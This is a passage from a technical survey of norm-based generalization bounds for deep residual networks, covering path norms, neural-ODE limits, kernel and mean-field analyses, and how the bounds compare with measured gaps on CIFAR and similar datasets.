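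The path norm is the sum, over all paths through the network, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along each path. Changing every input value by at most t changes the score by at most t times the path norm.

For a network with one channel, let W₁ = 2, U₁ = 0.25, W₂ = 1 and U₂ = −0.4. The four paths have weights 1, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2, so the path norm is 2.1. For a positive input x, all units are active and the score is 0.9x, because the paths partly cancel. The path norm does not account for this cancellation.

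### Products of layer norms

With one channel, the path norm equals the product of the block constants, here 1.5 × 1.4. With more channels it can be much smaller. Suppose a network has two channels, and every branch reads channel 1, applies a ReLU and adds three times the result to channel 2, which is the score. Each branch has Lipschitz constant 3, so each block constant is 4, and the product over ten blocks is about a million. But no branch reads channel 2, so no path uses two branches, and the path norm is 1 + 10 × 3 = 31. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) gives a PAC-Bayes bound for residual networks that still has one factor per layer, the spectral norm plus 1.

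Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro introduced path regularization in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015). For plain networks with a single score, they proved that the path norm never exceeds the product of the layers' largest absolute row sums. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues extended this result to networks with skip connections in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023). They also note that the gap between the product and the path norm can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of M and an outgoing weight of zero, while another has an incoming weight of zero and an outgoing weight of M. The product of the row sums is M², but the path norm and the network's output are both zero.

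Rescaling can also change the product of the norms, but it leaves the path norm unchanged. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 changes neither the function nor the path norm, because every path through the unit uses one incoming and one outgoing weight. Suppose a branch has two ReLU units, and W and U are both the identity matrix. Rescaling only the first unit in this way turns W into a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, and U into one with entries 0.1 and 1, so the product of their norms rises from 1 to 10.

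This advantage over row sums does not carry over to spectral norms, which depend on the signs of the weights. Let W be a 64 by 64 matrix with entries ±1/8 and orthogonal rows. Its spectral norm is 1, but the absolute values in each row add up to 8. If both matrices in each branch have this form, the product of the block constants for 16 blocks is at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536. The path norm grows by a factor of 1 + 8 × 8 = 65 per block and reaches about 10²⁹, close to the value Gonon and colleagues measured on a pretrained 18-layer ImageNet network. The perspective paper *What Survives of Path Norms?* concludes that path-norm bounds often remain several orders of magnitude too large. It argues that the list of path weights itself, which describes a network independently of rescaling, has more lasting value.

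### A higher price for nonlinearities

The 2015 bound of Neyshabur and colleagues multiplies the path norm by 2 for every layer. E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, removed this factor for residual networks by changing the norm. In their networks, a matrix V maps the input to the channels, L blocks of the form above follow, and a vector u turns the final channels into a score. The weighted path norm is the sum of the entries of

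|u|ᵀ (I + 3|U_L||W_L|) × … × (I + 3|U₁||W₁|) |V|,

where |A| is the matrix of absolute values. A path that crosses p ReLUs therefore counts 3^p times. In the one-channel example, the weighted norm is 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.2 = 5.5.

Suppose that each input consists of d values between 0 and 1. E and colleagues proved that the networks with a weighted path norm of at most Q satisfy

Rademacher complexity ≤ 3Q × √(2 ln(2d)/n),

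for any depth and any width. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the right-hand side is 0.056 × Q.

The proof proceeds block by block. Let r = √(2 ln(2d)/n), which is an upper bound on the complexity of linear functions whose coefficients have absolute values summing to at most 1. For a given set of random signs, the best such function is a single input coordinate or its negative, so there are only 2d candidates.

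The weighted norm of a hidden unit is the sum of the weighted values of all paths that end at it, including the factor 3 for its own ReLU. We claim that, in any block, the hidden units with weighted norm at most Q have complexity at most Qr.

- **First block.** A unit computes σ(w · Vx). Removing the ReLU cannot lower the bound, since the ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. What remains is a linear function of x whose absolute coefficients add up to at most Q/3, so the complexity is at most Qr/3.
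- **Later blocks.** Because of the skip connections, the input to a unit in block l + 1 is Vx plus everything that the earlier branches have added. After removal of the ReLU, the unit is a weighted sum of input values and earlier hidden units. If we scale each earlier unit to norm 1 and move its norm into its weight, the absolute weights add up to at most Q/3.
- **One class for all earlier units.** A unit from an early block could also sit in block l, with the branches in between set to zero. All the earlier units therefore belong to the class for block l, which the claim already covers.
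- **The price of a step.** A weighted sum can match random signs at most as well as its best single term, times the total weight Q/3. If this term is a linear function, it contributes at most r. If it is a hidden unit, its weight may be negative, so the proof has to allow for both signs, which gives 2r. Adding the two cases gives Q/3 × (r + 2r) = Qr.

The 3 in the norm is the factor that each ReLU introduces in the proof. No ReLU is applied to the score, so the last step has no division by 3, and the result is 3Qr.

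In the older argument, every layer contributes a factor of 2, even for a signal that takes the skip connection. E and colleagues write the result as a product of terms 2I + 2|U||W|. With 16 blocks, the path that takes every skip connection therefore has weight 2^16 = 65,536, compared with 1 in the weighted norm.

The bound still depends on depth, since Q usually grows with it. In a one-channel network of 16 blocks with |U||W| = 1/16, the ordinary path norm is 2.6 and the weighted one is 15.6. With |U||W| = 1, they are 65,536 and 4.3 billion. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) extends the approach to activation functions other than the ReLU, using a modified weighted norm for residual networks.

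### What the theorem assumes about the target

The complexity bound holds whatever function generates the labels. The main theorem of E and colleagues goes further and limits the error on new data before any training has taken place. For this it needs a target function f* with values between 0 and 1 that lies in the Barron space. These are the functions that one can write as an average of ReLU units,

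f*(x) = average over unit vectors ω of a(ω) × σ(ω · x).

The Barron norm ‖f*‖ is the smallest possible root-mean-square value of a(ω).

E and colleagues first show that a residual network with L blocks of m hidden units can approximate f* with a mean squared error of at most 16‖f*‖²/(Lm) and a weighted path norm of at most 12‖f*‖. They distribute the units of a two-layer network of width Lm over the blocks and let every block add its result to one extra channel, as in the two-channel example above, so no path crosses more than one ReLU.

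They then train with a penalty proportional to the weighted path norm. The network that minimizes the penalized loss can't be much worse than the one just constructed, so its squared error on new data is at most of order

‖f*‖²/(Lm) + (‖f*‖ + 1) × √(ln(2d)/n),

plus a confidence term. A version for noisy labels adds further small terms.

With the explicit constants, ‖f*‖ = 1 and 3,072 input values, the part of the estimate that depends on n is 6.1 for 50,000 images and falls below 1, the largest possible error, at about 1.8 million. One also can't compute the estimate for a real task, because the Barron norm of the target is unknown. Since the construction is a shallow network rearranged as a deep one, the theorem gives no reason to prefer depth. E and colleagues add that their result does not explain why residual networks generalize well without the penalty.

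They also compare norms by computing each one for a similar construction. The weighted path norm gives an error term independent of depth and width, while the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky gives one that grows as (Lm)^(3/2). Much of that growth comes from using zero as the reference weights. If the reference is instead the identity parts of the matrices, the term falls to √(Lm), which still grows with the size of the network.

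### Pooling, convolutions and the forward pass

Gonon and colleagues describe a network as a graph without cycles, in which each unit is a ReLU, the identity or a pooling unit that returns the k-th largest of its inputs. A skip connection is an extra edge in the graph. A convolution is the full matrix op(K), average pooling is an identity unit with equal weights, and batch normalization after training is a layer of fixed weights.

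For networks without biases, they proved that the average generalization gap is at most

The generalization bound is (4/√n) × B × λ × C × (largest path norm in the class), where C = √(D ln((3 + 2P)K) + ln((3 + 2P) d_in d_out/(1 + P))).

Here B ≥ 1 bounds the absolute values of the inputs, λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and D is the depth. K is the largest pooling window (1 if there is no pooling), P is the number of different kinds of max-pooling, and d_in and d_out are the numbers of inputs and outputs. Biases outside the pooling units are treated as weights from an extra input that always equals 1.

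The proof adapts the peeling argument of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir. A limit on the path norm does not limit individual weights, so Gonon and colleagues first rescale the network until the absolute weights into each hidden unit add up to 1 (or are all zero). They then remove the units step by step, treating ReLU, identity and pooling units as separate groups. This is why ln 2 per layer becomes ln(3 + 2P), plus ln K if the network has pooling windows. If the pooling units form complete layers that no skip connection bypasses, the window size counts only once per pooling layer. For a 152-layer ResNet, this lowers the depth part of C from about 24 to 13.

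In most networks, the unweighted norm more than compensates for the factor √D, which a bound without explicit depth does not have. For the squared loss, 3,072 inputs, a single score and 16 blocks without pooling, the main term is 42/√n times the path norm for Gonon and colleagues, and 50/√n times the weighted path norm for E and colleagues. The weighted norm is never smaller than the unweighted one. If nearly all the path weight crosses one ReLU, as in the construction for the Barron space, the bound of E and colleagues is better only above about 310 blocks.

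Listing the paths would be impossible in a network of realistic size, but computing the norm takes a single forward pass:

1. Replace every weight by its absolute value.
2. Replace every max-pooling unit by a unit that adds up its inputs.
3. Feed in an input whose values all equal 1, and add up the outputs.

In the one-channel example, the signal is 1 at the start, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 after the first block and 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.1 at the end. The second step is needed because two paths pass through a unit that takes the maximum of two inputs, but its output is only 1 when both inputs equal 1. The weighted norm also requires multiplying the output of each ReLU by 3.

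### What weight sharing gains

Each copy of a filter lies on its own paths, so the path norm includes every copy. The norm still does not grow with image size as the Frobenius norm of op(K) does. With circular padding, the forward pass that computes the norm gives every position of a feature map the same value, regardless of the map's size, and average pooling preserves that value.

Weight sharing does not reduce the path norm either. If every position had its own filter with the same absolute weights, the norm and the bound would stay the same. But the norm in the bound of Ledent and colleagues includes each shared filter only once.

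Consider a single layer of filters over P patches, where training sets a separate output weight for every position. For given random signs, the best network within a path-norm limit puts all of its norm on one filter at one position. A convolutional network can do the same by setting its other output weights to zero. The classes with and without weight sharing therefore have the same complexity, so the path-norm bound is no looser for ignoring the sharing.

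Weight sharing does reduce complexity if the network averages over all positions, as many residual networks do before their last layer. A locally connected network can still concentrate on one patch, but a convolutional network has to apply its filter everywhere. If the patches contain independent standard normal values and there is no activation function, the complexity of the convolutional class is smaller by a factor of at least √P, where P is the number of patches. With 64 patches, the convolutional class needs at least 64 times fewer examples, but the path-norm bound does not reflect this reduction.

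Gonon and colleagues suggest that a sharper analysis may be possible for weight sharing and for max-pooling. In max-pooling, only one of K incoming paths is active for any input, but the norm sums all K.

Path weights depend on each other even without weight sharing. If a hidden unit has incoming weights a and b and outgoing weights c and e, its four paths have weights ac, ae, bc and be. Any three determine the fourth if none is zero, because ac × be = ae × bc. *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm* (Zheng, Meng and colleagues, 2018) therefore builds a norm from a set of independent paths and reports that it followed the measured generalization of ReLU networks more closely than earlier measures did.

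### Tighter bounds since 2024

The path norm measures distance from zero, so it is large even for a network that training has barely changed. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the weights into each hidden unit with their change since initialization. In its experiments, the new norm was substantially smaller than the standard one. Its theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. In a deep network, a path contains several trained weights, and the change in their product depends on the sizes of the weights as well as on how much each one changed.

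Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) show in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* that the outputs of two deep networks differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their path weights, if corresponding weights have the same signs and the input values are at most 1. This holds for residual and convolutional networks and gives a cover of the class. However, the generalization bound obtained directly from this cover is looser than their 2023 bound.

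Rescaling also distorts PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare a distribution over the trained weights with one fixed in advance. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, proved that comparing the distributions of the path weights and their signs instead gives a valid bound that is never worse. This comparison is hard to compute, so they searched for the best rescaling of the ordinary weights. This typically cut the term that measures the difference between the distributions to about a quarter and the whole bound to about half, which brought some vacuous bounds below 100%.

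In *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, Yu (2025) proved upper and lower bounds on the error of fully connected networks of any depth trained with a path penalty. The upper bound contains the smaller of two terms, one of order 1/√n up to slowly growing factors and one of order W log(n)/n. As the width grows, the error falls, rises and falls again. Yu attributes the rise to the strong penalty that the theory prescribes for networks of intermediate width, which pulls the trained function away from the target. The result does not cover residual networks or training without the penalty.

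## Very deep residual networks with small or slowly changing branches

If the branches of a residual network keep a fixed strength, its path norm and the product of its block constants both grow exponentially with depth. Theorists avoid this growth by multiplying every branch by a factor that shrinks as the network gets deeper. With L blocks and the factor 1/L, the network computes

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + (1/L) × Wᵢ₊₁ σ(Hᵢ),

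where H₀ is the input, each Hᵢ is a vector of m numbers and each Wᵢ is an m by m matrix. If no matrix has a spectral norm above s, the product of the block constants stays below e^s at any depth.

### Depth as time

The formula is also Euler's method for solving a differential equation on a computer. The method divides time into short steps and, at each step, moves the state by the step length times the current rate of change. Here the step length is 1/L. As L grows, the output approaches the state at time 1 of the equation

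dH/dt = W(t) σ(H), starting from H = input,

where W(t) is the weight matrix at relative depth t = i/L. A model defined by such an equation is a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE.

This limit requires small branches and weights that change gradually with depth, so that W(t) is a well-behaved function of t. Suppose instead that a one-channel network has 1,000 blocks with independent random weights of mean zero and typical size 1. Each block changes the signal by about a thousandth of its size, but the changes have random signs and add up to only about 3%. As the depth grows, the network approaches the identity map, whatever the individual weights are.

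### Marion's bound for slowly changing weights

Marion (2023), in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks*, used gradual change to limit the hypothesis class. The class contains the scaled networks above that meet two conditions:

- The absolute entries of each matrix add up to at most a.
- No weight changes by more than v/L from one block to the next.

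The number v limits how fast a weight can change with depth. If v = 0, all blocks have the same weights. For ReLU networks, inputs of length at most X, target vectors of length at most Y and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the gap is at most

B(m + 1) √(ln(amn)/n) + B m² √v / n^(1/4), with B = 6√2 × max(e^a/a, 1) × (X e^a + Y),

plus a small confidence term. The depth L does not appear.

The first condition alone does not remove the dependence on depth. In the plain bound with the identity as reference, each layer is at most a/L away from the identity and has a Lipschitz constant close to 1. The sum over layers is then (L × (a/L)^(2/3))^(3/2) = a√L. Marion obtains this factor √L by treating each block as the single matrix I + W/L, which is not exact when the branch contains a ReLU. The covers of Graf and colleagues give the same √L for these networks, apart from their rounding.

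Marion's proof covers the weights and then transfers the cover to the networks:

1. **From weights to outputs.** Compare two networks from the class, and let D be the largest sum of absolute weight differences in any one layer. The outputs differ by at most (X/a) × e^(2a) × D. Each of the L layers adds an error that contains the factor 1/L, so the number of layers cancels.
2. **One weight across all layers.** The values of one weight in layers 1 to L, joined by straight lines, form a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most v. To approximate it within ε, start at the nearest point of a grid and then go up or down with slope v, choosing a new direction every ε/(2v). There are at most (16a/ε) × 4^(v/ε) such zigzag functions, however many layers the network has.
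3. **All weights.** A radius of ε/m² for each of the m² weights gives ln N(ε) ≤ m² ln(16m²a/ε) + m⁴v ln 4/ε.
4. **The gap.** Marion uses this cover at the single radius ε = 1/√n. The second term of ln N is then of order m⁴v√n. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives m²√v/n^(1/4).

For a = v = 1 and ε = 0.1, the second step needs about 170 million functions per weight. If the weight could take any value between −1 and 1 in each layer, a network with 1,000 layers would need 10^1000.

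The slow rate n^(−1/4) comes from using only one covering radius, although Marion attributes it to the infinite number of parameters in the limiting differential equation. With Dudley's integral, the same covering number would give a term of order 1/√n, because the integral of √(1/ε) converges at zero.

The bound depends much more strongly on width than on depth. It is even worse for convolutions, because the sum of the absolute entries of op(K) is d² times that of the kernel. On a 32 by 32 feature map, this multiplies a, which appears in an exponent, by 1,024.

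### What the experiment with 1,000 layers shows

Marion trained networks of width 30 and depth 1,000 on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The initial weights were smooth random functions of depth. The first experiment had ten training runs of 30 passes through the data, and after each pass Marion recorded the gap in the loss and the largest change in any weight between neighbouring layers. The two quantities were positively correlated. Each run contributed 30 of the 300 points, so the correlation could arise simply because both quantities grow during training.

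In a second experiment, Marion directly controlled how quickly the weights change across layers by penalising differences between neighbouring weight matrices. The generalization gap shrank as the penalty increased, but the test loss did not improve, so the gap shrank because the networks fitted the training data less well. Penalising only the largest difference was not effective. Marion points out that each training step then affects only the largest differences.

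The bound is vacuous for these networks. If the random functions have variance 1, the absolute entries of each 30 by 30 matrix add up to about 131 at the start of training, so e^(2a) is about 10^114. The first step of the proof uses a only as an upper limit on the spectral norm, which is about 2 for such matrices. Limiting the spectral norm separately would therefore replace most of this factor with e⁴ ≈ 55.

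### A bound without the condition on neighbouring layers

Huang and colleagues (2026) proved a bound that does not depend on the number of layers and does not limit the change between them. Their blocks have two matrices, and the branch factor is T/L:

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + (T/L) × (Wᵢ ψ(VᵢHᵢ + bias) + bias).

In the limit of infinite depth, T is the final time of the differential equation. A trained first layer turns the p input values into the m channels of H₀.

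The theorem assumes bounded inputs and labels and a loss that is Lipschitz on the range of possible outputs. In every matrix, the absolute entries of each row must add up to at most a, and no bias may exceed a. The activation function ψ can be the ReLU, the leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero), tanh and several others. For the ReLU, and a loss with Lipschitz constant λ, the capacity term is

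2√2 × mλa × (X√(2 ln(2p)) + 1 + T(1 + 2a)) × e^(2Ta²) / √n.

The proof follows the Rademacher complexity r of a single channel from block to block. One channel is enough, because renumbering the channels turns any permitted network into another permitted network, so all channels have the same hypothesis class. The branch adds a weighted sum of activations to the channel. Each of the two matrices contributes a factor a, and the possibility of negative weights contributes a factor 2, so

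rᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 + 2Ta²/L) × rᵢ + (T/L) × a(1 + 2a)/√n.

After L blocks, the first factor has grown to at most e^(2Ta²), and the second terms, before this growth is applied, add up to T × a(1 + 2a)/√n.

The full theorem also subtracts a term for activation functions that are flat around zero, such as a ReLU that starts at a positive threshold. This term is zero for the standard and leaky ReLU. It contains a constant that Huang and colleagues describe as hard to compute.

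For ReLU networks with a single output and no biases, the weighted path norm of E and colleagues already gives a bound of this kind, since the norm is at most proportional to e^(3Ta²) under the same limits on the rows. The 2026 theorem improves the exponent and extends the result to biases, several outputs and other activation functions. It also gives a matching bound for the limiting differential equation, which requires the weights' rate of change to be square-integrable, a weaker condition than Marion's fixed limit on that rate.

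The exponential factor remains the weak point. For a = 1, it is 7.4 when T = 1 and about 163,000 when T = 6, a value of T that Huang and colleagues use in their experiments. Convolutions are less of a problem than in Marion's bound, because the row sums of op(K) do not grow with the image size. However, m counts every position of every channel, so it is 65,536 for 64 channels on a 32 by 32 map.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about depth on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each network had four groups of L blocks, with L = 3, 6, 12 and 24 for T = 6, and L = 4, 8, 16 and 32 for T = 8. The gap between test and training loss did not grow with L, and the curves for the two deepest networks at each T largely coincided. They also varied the number of training images, n, from 10,000 to 50,000 and found that the gap closely followed constant/√n, especially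 on the two CIFAR datasets. These tests support the bound's dependence on L and n, but they do not show that the gap grows exponentially with T.

### Gradient descent that stays near its starting point

The bounds so far hold for every network in a class, regardless of how its weights were found. *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks* (Frei, Cao and Gu, 2019) restricts the class to networks whose weights gradient descent can reach from a random start.

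Their network is fully connected and classifies inputs of length 1 into two classes. A first ReLU layer produces m channels, and L − 1 blocks of the form x + θσ(Wx) follow, where θ is at most a constant divided by L. After one more ReLU layer, the score is the sum of half the units minus the sum of the other half. The initial weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/m, a common choice in practice. The analysis also assumes that some weighted average of random ReLU units, with bounded coefficients, separates the two classes with a margin of at least γ.

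Let τ be the largest Frobenius distance between any layer's current weights and its initial weights. Frei and colleagues first prove that, in a wide enough network, gradient descent with small steps stays within a small distance τ and still reaches a low training error. They then prove that all networks within distance τ together have a Rademacher complexity of at most

C × (τ^(4/3) √(m ln m) + τ√(m/n)),

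where C is a constant.

The proof replaces the network with its linear approximation in the weights around the starting point. The first term of the bound is the error of this approximation, and the second is the complexity of the linear function, which depends on the gradient of the score with respect to each layer's weights. The gradient norm is of order √m for the first and last layers and θ√m for each block, so the sum over all layers is of order √m × (2 + Lθ). If θ is 1/L, the L blocks together contribute as much as one ordinary layer, so depth cancels from the sum and appears only in logarithms in the required width.

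To reach a test error of ε, the theorem requires about ε⁻⁴ training examples, ε⁻² steps and a width m of ε⁻¹⁴, ignoring logarithms and powers of 1/γ. For an error of 10%, that is 10,000 examples and a width of 10¹⁴. The proof then sets τ to about ε⁶ = 10⁻⁶, while each initial weight matrix has a Frobenius norm of √(2m) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷, so the weights move by less than one part in ten trillion.

Frei and colleagues guarantee low training error by showing that the gradient of the last layer alone stays large enough for training to make progress. They need only upper bounds for the blocks. The skip connections carry the first layer's features to the last layer. The theorem therefore explains why extra depth does no harm, but it does not explain why depth would help.

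Frei and colleagues conclude that their result explains why residual networks are preferable, because all known guarantees for plain networks required a width at least polynomial in depth. Their argument compares two sufficient conditions, so it does not prove that deep plain networks need more width.

### Infinitely wide networks

As the width goes to infinity under the usual scaling of the weights, the linear approximation becomes exact. Training then amounts to fitting the data with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. Its value for two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output at those inputs, taken with respect to the weights.

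*Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compares these kernels for deep residual and deep plain networks. As depth goes to infinity, the functions that the plain network's kernel can represent become impossible to learn, but the residual kernel does not degenerate in this way. In an extreme case, a kernel is useless because it has the same value for every pair of different inputs, so the fitted function makes the same prediction for every new input.

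Unlike the results of Frei and colleagues, this comparison shows that the plain architecture fails, not just that its guarantee is weaker. But it holds in a limit where the weights hardly move, so the network can't learn new features. Huang and colleagues (2020) describe it as a partial justification for why residual networks generalize better.

A different scaling lets the weights move during training. In the mean-field limit, each layer averages over its units instead of dividing their sum by the square root of the width. An infinitely wide layer is then a probability distribution over units, and training changes this distribution according to a differential equation. *Generalization of Scaled Deep ResNets in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to residual networks of infinite width and depth, with a branch factor of order 1/L and a further factor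 β multiplying the output.

They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far training moves the distributions. If this divergence is at most r, and r is small enough, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order β√(r/n). Their final theorem bounds the error rate on new data by a term of order 1/√n plus a confidence term, with constants that depend on the input dimension. Activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh satisfy the conditions, but the ReLU does not.

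The convergence theorem bounds r by order n²/β², and this bound alone would give a complexity of order √n. The 1/√n rate therefore relies on the final theorem's additional assumption that a network of the same kind generates the labels.

The result also stays closer to the kernel setting than its framework requires. The proof controls training only while the distributions stay within a distance of order 1/n of their starting point, and the convergence theorem guarantees this by requiring β to be at least of order n². As in the proof of Frei and colleagues, the output layer alone guarantees that the training loss falls. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show under their assumptions that the distributions move far from the start, and suggest that stronger assumptions about the data might make this possible.

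### Do standard residual networks meet these conditions?

Standard residual networks add the branch without any factor, and Marion notes that the factor 1/L is not common practice. An unscaled network can still belong to these classes, since x + Wσ(x) equals x + (1/L)(LW)σ(x), a scaled network with weights L times as large. But with these larger weights, either the conditions on the weights fail or the constants become very large. In the bound of Huang and colleagues (2026), a branch factor of 1 means T = L, so 16 blocks with a = 1 give e³² ≈ 8 × 10¹³.

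Sedghi and colleagues measured layer norms of 2.5 to 2.8. The product of the norms for a branch with two such layers is about 7, which suggests that the branches of trained networks do not become weak without an explicit factor. However, batch normalization also affects a branch's strength, so these norms alone do not determine it.

Marion's second condition fails from the start of training under standard initialization, which draws each layer's weights independently, so neighbouring matrices differ by as much as the weights themselves. This makes v proportional to L, and the factor √L returns. The condition is also undefined where the number of channels changes, because the matrices on either side have different shapes. Smooth initial weights avoid the first problem. Marion reports that Sander and colleagues (2022) proved that such weights stay smooth during training, with v independent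 of depth.

Width is an even greater obstacle to applying the theorem of Frei and colleagues than the branch factor. ResNet18 has between 64 and 512 channels, and the features of a useful network change during training.

There is some evidence that adding the factor would do little harm to performance. Marion cites preliminary experiments by Sander and colleagues in which the factor did not hurt performance, and improved it when all blocks had the same weights. The experiments of Huang and colleagues (2026) include networks with a branch factor of 1. The table shows the networks' test accuracy, in percent, after training on 50,000 images.

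| T | Blocks per group | Branch factor | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 95.85 | 92.84 | 72.52 |
| 6 | 24 | 1/4 | 95.71 | 93.58 | 74.72 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 95.81 | 93.50 | 73.18 |
| 8 | 32 | 1/4 | 95.81 | 93.82 | 74.51 |

The deeper networks with weaker branches were 0.3 to 2.2 points more accurate on the CIFAR datasets and about equally accurate on SVHN. Depth and branch factor change together in these rows, so the gain could come from the extra layers. Isolating the effect of the branch factor would require comparing scaled and unscaled networks of the same depth. Even the deepest networks here have a branch factor of 1/4, while T = 1 with 32 blocks per group would require 1/32.

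## What the bounds give on trained networks

A capacity term can be far larger than the measured generalization gap and still be informative if it is larger for networks that generalize worse. Researchers testing bounds on trained networks therefore check both the size of a bound and how it ranks the networks.

### A ResNet18 without batch normalization

Graf and colleagues evaluated their two bounds on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained each network for 200 passes through the data, without data augmentation. They also replaced the trained shortcuts with a fixed map, fixed the weights of the last layer, and removed all biases and batch normalization.

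With batch normalization, the size of a kernel does not affect the normalized output, because if the weights grow tenfold, the layer divides by a tenfold larger spread. A norm-based bound therefore has to include the normalization layer, whose Lipschitz constant can be very large, as described in the section on skip connections. Graf and colleagues also wanted to limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer during training, and such a limit could stop a normalization layer from normalizing.

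Without normalization, the network had a test error of 24% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.7% for the ResNet18 that Delattre and colleagues trained without a norm penalty. The lack of data augmentation probably accounts for part of the difference. Very deep networks are difficult to train without normalization, so the experiment covers only 18 layers.

The first three rows of the table show the networks trained without limits on their weights. The layer norm and the distance from the initial weights are medians over the layers. The capacities are bounds on the Rademacher complexity, and the generalization bound contains twice the capacity.

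| Dataset | Layer norm | Distance | Training error | Test error | Gap | Norm version | Parameter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.63 | 60.3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.17 | 129.1 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.05 | 287.3 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 |
| CIFAR-10, limited | 0.80 | 50.0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 |
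| CIFAR-100, limited | 0.80 | 70.0 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet, limited | 0.80 | 130.0 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 |

All twelve capacities give vacuous bounds. The parameter version is by far the smaller, but its value is 880 on 50,000 images, and its bound would fall below 100% only with about 150 billion images.

In the last three rows, Graf and colleagues limited both the norm of each layer and its distance from the initial weights. After every 15 training steps, they moved each kernel to the nearest one that satisfied the distance limit and then to the nearest one that satisfied the norm limit. The rows show the strictest limits that did not increase the test error. They used the test images to find these limits, which is reasonable for learning how far the capacity can fall, but not for choosing a network.

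The limits reduced the norm-based capacity by a factor of 56 on CIFAR-10, 650 on CIFAR-100 and 50,000 on Tiny ImageNet, while the parameter-based capacity fell by only 11% to 19%. Graf and colleagues define excess capacity as the capacity a network can give up without losing accuracy. They conclude that harder tasks mainly lead to more excess capacity, since the networks trained under the limits have similar norm-based capacities on all three datasets. When they tightened both limits further, test error rose faster on the harder datasets.

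The CIFAR-10 values also show the effect of the skip connections. If every layer had the median norm, the product of the Lipschitz constants of the eight blocks would be about 44,000 without limits and about 100 with them. Without skip connections, 16 layers with norm 0.8 would have a product of 0.03.

The gap fell in the limited networks mainly because the training error rose. On CIFAR-100, the training error rose from 0 to 36%, while the test error fell only from 54% to 52%. The training error therefore predicts the test error better, but the network classifies new images only slightly better.

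### Plain convolutional networks

Graf and colleagues also compared twelve published formulas, including their own, on two plain convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The six-layer network had a test accuracy of 72.5%, and the eleven-layer network had 77.9%. Both fitted the training data, so the deeper network had the smaller generalization gap. For the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, they replaced the published numerical constant of 36 with 48 because they found an error in the original proof.

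All the bounds were above 1. The smallest were those of Lin and Zhang and the parameter version of Graf and colleagues, which depend most on the number of weights. That number ranks this pair of networks wrongly, since the eleven-layer network has about 5.3 million weights and the six-layer one about 2.4 million. The norm version of Graf and colleagues was smaller than the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, as expected, because it counts each shared weight once. Peeling bounds, which multiply Frobenius norms, grew fastest with depth. Ledent and colleagues (2025), who evaluated their rank-based bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10, also describe earlier norm-based bounds as largely vacuous by large margins.

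Long and Sedghi tested how the generalization gap depends on the number of weights W. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and varied W by changing only the number of channels. For each width they tried several learning rates and batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128, with five random initializations per setting. The gap stayed almost flat as W grew, while the distance β from the initial weights tended to fall. The gap rose with the product W × β, as their theorem suggests.

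The product leaves out part of the theorem, whose capacity term is proportional to √(W(β + ln λ)/n) for β of at least 5, where λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Doubling the number of channels multiplies W by about four, so β + ln λ would have to fall to a quarter of its value to keep the bound constant. A smaller β can account for only part of that drop, because ln λ does not shrink with the width. Long and Sedghi do not give a numerical value for the bound.

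### Small tests with the squared loss

Galanti and colleagues report the most favourable numbers. In the preprint of their work, they trained two convolutional networks, with 247,000 and 650,000 weights, to distinguish the first two classes of CIFAR-5m, a set of six million synthetic images made by a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They used the squared loss for 5,000 passes over the training data, held the norm of every layer except the last fixed, and limited the last layer's norm with weight decay.

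The plotted quantity is ρ/√n, where ρ is the product of the kernels' Frobenius norms and the spectral norm of the last weight matrix.

| Training images n | ρ, 5 layers | ρ/√n, 5 layers | Gap, 5 layers | ρ, 6 layers | ρ/√n, 6 layers | Gap, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.5 | 4.45 | 0.182 | 277.8 | 12.4 | 0.210 |
| 5,000 | 68.4 | 0.97 | 0.019 | 298.3 | 4.22 | 0.028 |
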